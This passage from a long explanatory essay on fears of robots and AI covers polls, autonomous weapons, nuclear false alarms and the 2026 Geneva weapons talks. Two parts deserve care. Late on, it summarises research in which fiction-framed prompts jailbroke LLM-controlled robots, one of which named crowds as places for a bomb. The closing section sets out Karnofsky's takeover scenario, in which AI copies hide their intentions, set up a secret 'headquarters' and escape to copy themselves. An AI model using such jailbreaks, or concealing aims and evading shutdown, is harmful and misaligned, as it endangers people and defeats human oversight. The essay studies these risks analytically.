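Yglesias, who had put the question to Piper, largely agrees with skluug. He thinks the instructive part is the nuclear war that Skynet starts offscreen, not the android with the shotgun. He also says the films show why blowing up one laboratory wouldn't solve the problem, since rival armed forces would continue the research. skluug finds some precedent for films helping a cause in the philosopher Toby Ord's account of asteroid defence, which won political support around the time of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. But astronomers had also just watched a comet hit Jupiter, and AI risk has had no equally clear demonstration.

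In *followup on terminator*, skluug conceded that readers had raised plenty of valid objections. The Terminator comparison conveys a machine's motive fairly well, but it misrepresents the means by suggesting humanoid soldiers and a roughly even fight. It may also lead listeners to conclude that the speaker got the worry from films. Neither side offers a test on a real audience, so whether to use the comparison remains a matter of judgement. Yglesias recommends naming Skynet and immediately setting the androids aside, which seems to keep most of the benefit.

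### The cost of being quoted

In 2014 a reporter tried to interview academics and robotics professionals about a robot takeover, and four well-known figures declined. A fifth, who spoke only on background, said that people in the field feared for their credibility if they discussed such things in public, and thought others had already explained the topic well enough. Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse* bases its headline on this account, but one unnamed source is weak evidence, and the four who declined may have been busy or uninterested.

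The people who did talk included the editor of a robotics business publication, the managing director of an industry group, and Louis Del Monte, a physicist and author who predicted that machines cleverer than humans might try to turn people into cyborgs. This suggests that if cautious researchers decline to comment, reporters will print the more colourful forecasts. The subject then looks less respectable, which gives the next researcher a better reason to decline.

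By 2023 it had clearly become less risky, at least for eminent people, to voice this fear publicly. That May, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Predictions that failed on their dates

Warwick's publisher said robots could be as intelligent as humans by 2007, but none were. Anyone who remembers a few such predictions has some reason to discount the next one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked what respondents found "most implausible or problematic" about a text on P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. One complained that the text resembled the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to the respondent, Kurzweil extrapolates the growth of computing until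 a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons, and treats that as human-level intelligence. De Garis's arithmetic had the same weakness.

This is a good objection to a way of setting dates, but it doesn't rule out the event coming later or by some other route. Sceptics have also made bad predictions. Russell's favourite example is from 11 September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One well-chosen anecdote does not show that sceptics are usually wrong, only that a confident denial is also a forecast and can be wrong.

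People may also discount forecasts that are sound. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list several psychological barriers to taking warnings of extinction seriously. One is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps multiplying, which makes a danger look remote until shortly before it arrives. People also avoid thinking about death, and they struggle to relate extinction to their own lives. They become concerned more readily when the discussion is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

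*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticizes two publications from the same year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi reads them as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. As with earlier warnings, if the decade passes without either outcome, later warnings will be easier to ridicule, whatever their merits.

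### The charge of distraction

In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), the computer scientist Michael Littman said that trading programs crashing the economy and power grids overreacting to fluctuations were real concerns, but computers "suddenly waking up" were not. Eight years later, an editorial in the journal *Nature* demanded that people "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). A committee of the British House of Lords also warned that exaggerated apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee also said nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

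The charge is about priorities, so it could be true even if the danger were real. It is also partly a psychological claim, which experiments can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

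One group of participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then judged what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were "within the next ten years", and how significant each would be if it happened.

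As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes, by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose slightly. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

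In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found no such effect, so the drop may well have been due to chance. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* adds that Emma Hoes announced the paper with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom", which makes it hard to suspect her of wanting to find no effect.

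The finding is strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, but we can infer much less from it about governments and research funders. Participants can rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas legislatures have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas have left documented harms less visible. Fabrizio Gilardi himself drew a modest conclusion in a University of Zurich press release, saying that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

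### Whether people still dismiss the fear

American news outlets widely covered the possible threat from AI in September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that several current and former employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that companies should pace themselves. People had once risked their credibility by raising the subject, but now the heads of the industry were raising it too.

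Several polls followed within weeks, and their results depended heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of American adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 25 per cent not so concerned or not concerned at all. That wording makes it easy to agree. When an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked about the risks of AI's growth, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

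The poll in The Blaze, which the firm Public First conducted for Politico among 2,064 adults, falls between these two. In it, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Together, the polls suggest that roughly a third of Americans think the danger is large and that a somewhat smaller share dismiss it. They do not show how much the September warnings changed people's minds. Fifty-three per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same proportion as when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March. Trust in the leaders of AI companies does not explain the worry either, since 74 per cent had little or no trust in them.

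However, most people worry more about other dangers than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a survey of 2,051 adults, although most worried about both. Contrary to what Obernolte supposed, these answers do not much resemble a *Terminator* film, though people were choosing from the pollsters' options rather than naming dangers themselves.

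Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears had similar results in spring 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh. The coverage presented this as a first for AI, but Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* says that the researchers had never asked about AI before. So the ranking cannot show that the fear has grown.

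It is harder to count the experts who dismiss the fear. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Someone who gives that estimate thinks the catastrophe unlikely but can hardly regard it as a joke. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* named the belief that it is impossible, while another said that the pressing danger was "evil corporations", not evil AI.

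Some powerful people still dismiss the fear outright. The Pulse of NH reports that Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Within the industry, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of their company Mechanize, that critics who say their work will destroy the world offer no standard argument they could respond to. They are at least asking for reasons, which people who compare the fear to films usually don't do.

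Nearly all these figures concern AI, and people seem to fear robots differently. *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, commissioned by Hexagon, a measurement-technology company. The share who worried that "something might go wrong" when they thought about robots ranged from 29 per cent in South Korea to 52 per cent in Britain. Asked about the growing use of robots at work, 51 per cent worried about hacking or misuse, 41 per cent about physical harm and 41 per cent about losing jobs. Hexagon concludes that familiarity reduces anxiety, but Chinese adults, who were the most likely to have seen or used a robot, were as worried as Germans, at 44 per cent.

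Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* describes a US survey in which people expected robots to take other people's jobs within five years, and quotes a partner at the firm behind it saying robotics still feels "a little bit distant". Neither report gives a figure for how many people fear that robots will end humanity. People also disagree about what counts as a robot, with 56 per cent of British adults and 76 per cent of Chinese adults telling Hexagon that they include AI chatbots.

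## The case that weapons make unintelligent machines dangerous

Bundy holds that unintelligent machines endanger individuals rather than humanity, except when people allow a machine to launch weapons of mass destruction. Many people who worry about robots have a similar danger in mind. They expect armed forces to give weapons to machines that judge situations badly, so that the kind of mistake that kills one factory worker could kill a great many people. They do not expect machines to become clever or to rebel.

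An armed machine can be dangerous without being intelligent, because people give it the weapon, tell it what to attack and leave it to act unsupervised. It would need far more ability to get weapons for itself.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and newspapers call such weapons "killer robots", but as the Turkish outlet Anews points out, the definition depends on what a weapon does, not how it looks. It need not use AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy has mounted on ships since 1980, can fire on incoming missiles by itself, following fixed rules about their speed and course.

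A remotely piloted drone is different because a person watches its camera feed, picks the target and decides whether to fire. The aircraft may still hold its height and course automatically.

Diplomats have needed a more exact wording, and a group of governmental experts (GGE) has worked on one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if someone uses it only to destroy objects or cause injury.

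The clause about parameters matters because a human is involved at some point in the use of every weapon. Suppose a commander sends a drone into a valley to destroy any tank it finds there. The commander has chosen a class of targets, but the drone chooses the individual tank, so it is an autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguishes such a class from a specific set of targets the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation.

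Many drones in Ukraine are close to being autonomous weapons. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), AI takes control of them for the last 500 metres of the approach. If the pilot has already chosen a vehicle as the target, the software only steers. If the software can switch to another vehicle after the radio link fails, the drone is an autonomous weapon, because the software then selects the target. Somebody watching from the ground could not tell the two cases apart.

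### False alarms and the missile-defence plan

Bundy's example of a dumb machine that might have endangered humanity is the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and X-ray lasers fired from space would destroy the missiles as they rose. This had to happen within seconds, which left no time for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action before the machine takes it. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the system would most likely react to a false alarm and set off the nuclear war that its designers wanted to prevent. Bundy does not explain how its reaction would start a war, but the proposed lasers drew their power from nuclear explosions, and Soviet commanders who saw these in space might well have taken them for the start of an American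 attack.

Early-warning systems have mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for missiles. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and its computers reported a massive attack. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. Both times, knowledge that didn't come from the sensors helped people reject the alarm.

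A rough calculation shows why even a very accurate detector needs such a person. Suppose that a warning system checks for missiles once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. A year has 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of false alarms a year is

525,600 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.53.

A system that makes one check a minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 41 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^525,600). Over ten years the chance rises to 99.5 per cent. To bring the ten-year figure below 1 per cent, engineers would have to reduce the error rate to about one in 520 million checks. They could hardly confirm that rate by testing, because the system would run for an average of about a thousand years between false alarms.

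Nearly all the alarms would be false. If a real attack came once in a thousand years on average, and the system never missed one, it would raise more than 500 false alarms for every true one. If an officer reviewed each alarm and caught 99 out of 100 false ones, the chance that the system acts on a false alarm within ten years would fall from 99.5 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is still worrying.

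The figures are invented, and they overstate the machine's reliability because the calculation treats each check as independent. The moon rises every day, and a radar that mistakes it for missiles once will do so again. A second radar of the same design would make the same mistake. The officer's 99 per cent is also too high unless the officer has time to think and a source of information besides the screen. The people turning the keys in Munroe's robot uprising have no such source.

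Bundy and others from Edinburgh met British Ministry of Defence scientists working on the initiative, who admitted that they shared the critics' analysis. The plan later became what Bundy calls a saner programme. He hopes that weapons developers have learned the lesson, but the episode also shows a government promoting an automatic system that some of its allies' experts thought would misfire.

### The arguments from error and accountability

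On an ordinary battlefield, a false alarm means an attack on the wrong person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, bases much of its opposition to autonomous weapons on this risk. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says the ICRC contrasts these weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable once it is fired.

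International humanitarian law, which already applies to these weapons, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions. A camera may detect a man with a rifle without showing whether he is a soldier, a farmer guarding his sheep or a soldier trying to surrender. Judging proportion is harder still, because the likely civilian deaths must be weighed against the military value of the attack, and a drone's sensors provide no information about that value.

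This argument is strongest for weapons that hunt people and weaker for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, where few civilian craft move as fast as a missile. The ICRC makes a similar distinction. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. Its case for banning weapons that target people does not depend wholly on error rates, because it also objects to machines making life-and-death decisions at all, however good their sensors are.

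In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about accountability. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its programmers may have been unable to foresee the decision and its commander unable to control it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for those deaths.

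But a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will hit can be to blame for releasing it, much like someone who fires into fog. The state that deployed it is also responsible. Sparrow's argument is more convincing for a weapon that passed every reasonable test and then failed in a way nobody had imagined. It affects the size of the danger mainly because people who expect no blame for an accident have less reason to prevent one.

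### Russell's argument from scale

Stuart Russell, who finds Hollywood's armies of evil robots silly, has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. His main argument, set out in *Human Compatible* (2019), is that they reduce the number of people an attack requires. A million rifles are of little use without about a million soldiers. A remotely piloted drone still needs a pilot, and a large one such as the American Reaper needs a crew of two. Weapons that can find their own targets don't each need an operator, so a small group could launch as many as it could afford. Russell therefore counts autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction, even if each one carries only enough explosive to kill one person.

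Armies have always needed many people, which has been a safeguard because soldiers can refuse, desert or talk. Russell's argument implies that autonomous weapons could let a government or a gang act without soldiers' consent. Mother Jones quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, as saying that individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors can easily buy or make such weapons. The UN human rights office has also warned of their spread to non-state actors.

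More accurate machines would make fewer mistakes in lawful hands, which weakens the argument from error, but they would also be more useful for a massacre, which strengthens this one. An attacker who does not care who dies could use a much less capable machine, perhaps one with software that only recognises a human shape, so Bundy's narrow machines would be well suited to such an attack.

Russell is right that the number of operators no longer limits how many weapons an attacker can use, but manufacturing and transport still do. Somebody has to build the weapons, charge them, move them within range and launch them before anyone notices. Defenders also have guns, nets and drones of their own.

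### Arkin's case for robots that obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines might eventually fight more lawfully than people. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) begins with the record of human soldiers. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about one in ten admitted mistreating noncombatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

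Arkin then lists what a robot could do better than a human soldier. It has no life to protect, so its designers can have it hold fire when in doubt, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Its judgement does not suffer from anger, exhaustion or a wish to avenge a friend. People under stress also tend to fit new evidence to what they already expect, and Arkin thinks a machine could avoid this. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could record what they did and report abuses. Arkin has proposed software called an ethical governor, which would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any attack that broke them. He doesn't claim that present weapons meet this standard, and he has supported a moratorium until somebody can show that they do.

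The point about holding fire is good, and critics who compare autonomous weapons with an ideally careful soldier tend to miss it. But an ethical governor applies its rules to a description of the scene that other software produces. If that software labels a farmer as a combatant, the governor will approve an attack on him. Machines also lack pity as well as anger. Some soldiers have refused orders to kill civilians, but an owner who wanted a massacre could remove the governor, so Arkin's proposal does not answer Russell's argument.

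Evidence could settle whether machines would on average commit fewer unlawful killings than people. This would require records of comparable attacks by both, including the mistakes, but armies mostly keep such records secret.

### Battlefield use up to late 2026

The best-known early case comes from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had attacked autonomously or that they had killed anyone.

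Five years later, observers still disagree about how common such weapons are. The ICRC says autonomous weapons are a reality and are spreading fast. In the Los Angeles Times report, activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflicts but not widely deployed. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes fully autonomous military robots as "not yet widely used in combat".

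Drones in Ukraine have gradually become more autonomous. Besides the drones that steer themselves over the last 500 metres, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* describes a single operator assigning a task to a group of drones instead of flying each by hand. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to stop needing an operator, while a person still decides whether to strike. That would preserve human control over each attack but put one person in charge of more and more machines, which is the trend that worries Russell.

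Much of the military AI in the news is not an autonomous weapon. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the Pentagon has used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, in the war against Iran. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, says that American and Israeli forces carried out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran with AI targeting systems. If a person approves each target the software suggests, the weapon does not select its own targets. But approval can become a formality. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets nonstop for 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. There were presumably several teams, but outsiders do not know how many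 there were or how long they took.

Civilian deaths from drones do not prove that the drones were autonomous either. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties that a UN report counted for the first half of 2026. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure covers all drone strikes and does not show that a machine chose any of the victims.

The human role in a particular attack is often unknown, as Anews acknowledges. Without the attacker's own records, an investigator usually cannot find out whether an operator confirmed the target or what the software did after losing contact. A drone's makers may truthfully say it has a mode requiring human approval, while a unit at the front uses another mode. This makes it hard to count autonomous attacks, and even harder to tell how often they go wrong.

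### Robots that people talked into planning attacks

Someone could also turn a civilian robot into a weapon by getting it to follow harmful instructions. Older industrial robots repeat a fixed program, but many newer ones run on foundation models, the large, general AI models that also power chatbots. Owners give instructions in ordinary language, and the model works out a plan. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes how Barez and colleagues in the United States tested whether the safeguards in such models still work when the model controls a body.

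The researchers tested a range of AI-controlled robots using only text, without tampering with the hardware. The robots refused openly violent commands, but the refusals stopped when the researchers presented harmful requests as fiction. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places to put an explosive device. Barez, who leads technical work on AI governance at the University of Oxford, gives no success rates.

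Some of the experiments are older than his article. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an account from the University of Pennsylvania, attributes them to research by the engineer George Pappas and others. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by Pappas's group, gives more detail. "Jailbreaking" means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. The group tested a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled Jackal robot whose plans came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used the older GPT-3.5. An automated search for effective wordings often succeeded with every harmful task the group tried.

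These results show that safeguards designed for chatbots do not reliably protect the people around a robot. They do not show that a robot would attack anyone unprompted, since a person gave it the harmful goal each time. Choosing where to place a bomb is also much easier than obtaining one. The language models in the 2024 tests are now old, and the success rates may not apply to newer ones. A robot dog would let a bomber keep at a distance and perhaps stay anonymous, but the victims would be the people in one crowd. The danger grows if thousands of robots run on the same model, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one may work on all of them.

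A robot can also do harm that nobody intended. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water, which is safe over a mug but would scald a child's hand. A chatbot can refuse to give anyone a bomb recipe, but a robot has to judge the circumstances each time. Robots' physical abilities may be improving faster than their judgement. In 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, while the best robot time the year before was over two and a half hours, though the 2026 robot had a mapped course, its own lane and a support crew.

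In *Beyond alignment*, a 2026 *Science Robotics* paper, Robey, Ravichandran, Barez, Pappas and colleagues call for several layers of safeguards: explicit rules for the model, checks at several stages between instruction and movement, and training data about safety. Barez also proposes protections that work even when the model is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arm cannot enter. These protections would help greatly in a hospital, but not against an army or a criminal who had removed the brake.

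### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States could limit autonomous weapons by treaty, and most of them want to. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. The convention has 128 parties, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The governmental experts had adopted their report on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript. An earlier draft, which Al-Monitor (2026) described in March, called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". RBC-Ukraine reports that in September the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling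 for negotiations on an instrument.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year. The ICRC asked for the same timetable, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for binding rules by the end of 2026. More than 100 states wanted new law. Ukraine, China and Iran were among those that supported a new protocol or said they were open to one, even though all three have good military reasons to want such weapons.

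Russia led the opposition. The United States also resisted a binding treaty and proposed spending five years on the matter, but diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates were at least looking for a statement everyone could accept. Israel objected to binding rules too. According to Antena 3, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. But Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, so the French position is uncertain. Some of the reluctant states argued that existing humanitarian law is enough.

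The dispute was over a few words. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he is openly critical of both countries. The majority gave up a binding "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone.

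The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told reporters the path to binding rules was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both are right, but any party can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters of binding rules could take the matter to the General Assembly or negotiate among themselves, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

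### When the harm would reach the scale of humanity

A successful treaty in Geneva would have covered conventional weapons, which alone seem unlikely to threaten the human species. If Russell's swarm had ten million drones and each killed one person, it would be among the worst atrocities in history and would kill about one person in 800 worldwide. To kill everyone, the attackers would need billions of weapons, and people would have to keep making and transporting them while the survivors hid or fought back. A small group with such a swarm might seize a country and hold it by terror, but as long as people commanded the weapons, this would be human tyranny rather than a machine takeover.

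Nuclear weapons are different because a mistake by one machine can do as much damage as the same mistake by many. A 2022 paper in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and even the higher estimates leave survivors. Such a war would still harm humanity by any ordinary standard, and a machine no more intelligent than the radar in Greenland could start it.

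Two automatic systems facing each other are more dangerous than one. If each has the error rate in the example above, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm within a year is 65 per cent instead of 41. When one system strikes in response to a false alarm, the other detects a real attack and retaliates as its designers intended. This can happen even though neither machine has a motive and neither government wants a war, because each government has decided in advance to strike back if attacked and relies on a machine to detect the attack. Warwick's rival missile systems, which neither country dares to switch off, would put governments in this position.

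Bundy's exception therefore holds only if people remove the human check or leave it too little time to work. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and it did not specify how much time or independent information the person deciding should have.

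## The case that capable machines could acquire destructive means

People who fear armed robots usually imagine an army handing over the weapons. Some writers argue that a capable enough machine could get weapons, or something equally destructive, without an army's help. It would not even need a body to begin with, since a person with a computer and a bank account can already hire, buy and steal without leaving the house. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

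1. AI systems will match skilled people at planning, persuasion and technical work.
2. Systems with those skills can act on the world through networks, money and human helpers.
3. By acting in these ways, they can acquire destructive means.
4. The people and machines defending humanity will fail to stop them.

The argument is only that such systems could have the means and opportunity to do enormous harm. It doesn't establish a motive, and Holden Karnofsky, who gave one of its best-known versions, leaves motive out deliberately. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he asks readers to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He then considers whether the systems would win, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks anyone who agrees they would win should already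 be worried, because very few things on earth could end civilisation if they tried. That is a good reason to demand evidence about what such systems would try to do, but it isn't evidence that they would try to overthrow humanity.

### Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies

Other versions of the argument rely on a machine far cleverer than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one with "cognitive superpowers" that could manipulate people and invent weapons that overwhelm any army. Karnofsky thinks the danger remains even if machines never get much beyond human level, because there could be so many.

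He starts with a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Developers use an enormous amount of computation to train such a system and comparatively little to run it afterwards, so once training ends, the same hardware can run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the system arrives around 2036. Training takes 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP a second. The computation that went into training would therefore keep one copy running for

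10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to

10^16 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 317 million years,

or one year each for 317 million copies. That is about 6 per cent of the world's five billion or so people of working age, and more than a hundred times the number in the US armed forces, reserves included. How many copies could run at the same time depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the answer is 317 million. If it took 100 days, the hardware must have been more than three times as powerful, and it could run about 1.2 billion.

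The estimated number of copies is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers, the computation used to train the system and the computation needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times the computation she expected to be available in 2036. With her figure for running a copy, the hardware could run 32 million copies for a year. If training also took a tenth as much computation, the hardware could run only 3.2 million. Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his, because they also make training take much more computation. Even 3.2 million copies would outnumber the US armed forces, but they would need to acquire much more hardware before they could rival humanity, as his argument requires.

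He expects they would. Copies could earn money as programmers, scientists or traders and use it to rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. People would probably make many of the copies for them, because it would be profitable.

But the number of copies may be a poor guide to what they could do. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a problem that one can't solve may be beyond them all. Having many copies also does little to speed up an experiment that takes a month or a factory that takes a year to build.

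### Acting on the world without a body

Karnofsky answers the objection that copies on servers are only software by comparing them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Everyone would take that threat seriously, he argues, even though none of the attackers could set foot on earth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A system that can talk to users can ask them for help, pay them, trick them or blackmail them, much as crime bosses have run their operations from prison. With direct access to the internet, it can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It can also use robots, which it might hack or which a company might put under its control.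 Yudkowsky and Soares think robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. They also think a superintelligent system might not need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples of software influencing people without any plan to do so. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that flattered its users, the number who demanded it back surprised some of the company's researchers. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. A system trying to gather supporters could presumably do better. But complaining about a product or going to a parade carries little risk, whereas someone who helps with a serious crime risks prison. A jailed crime boss also starts with money, a reputation and lieutenants who already fear him, all of which a new AI system would have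 to acquire.

Even a system with human helpers would run on servers that people can switch off. Karnofsky considers this a real obstacle but not a decisive one. The systems he describes would need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could operate safely. Human allies might rent it in their own names, or the systems might hide from a company what its servers were doing. From there they could make money, build military equipment and recruit more allies, until governments were as hesitant to attack them as they are to attack many small countries. In the meantime, they would mostly behave well while waiting for a chance to revolt.

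Karnofsky concedes that if the systems' intentions became obvious too early, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The systems would therefore have to keep their intentions hidden, or at least ambiguous, while doing things that leave traces, such as renting buildings and moving money. The plan also assumes that the headquarters could keep running, which depends on how much human labour it would need.

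He thinks limiting the number of AI systems would not remove the danger. If most of the world's computing power were available for rent and very little of it ran advanced AI, there would be, in a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could then copy itself with hardly any competition.

### Whether intelligence brings power

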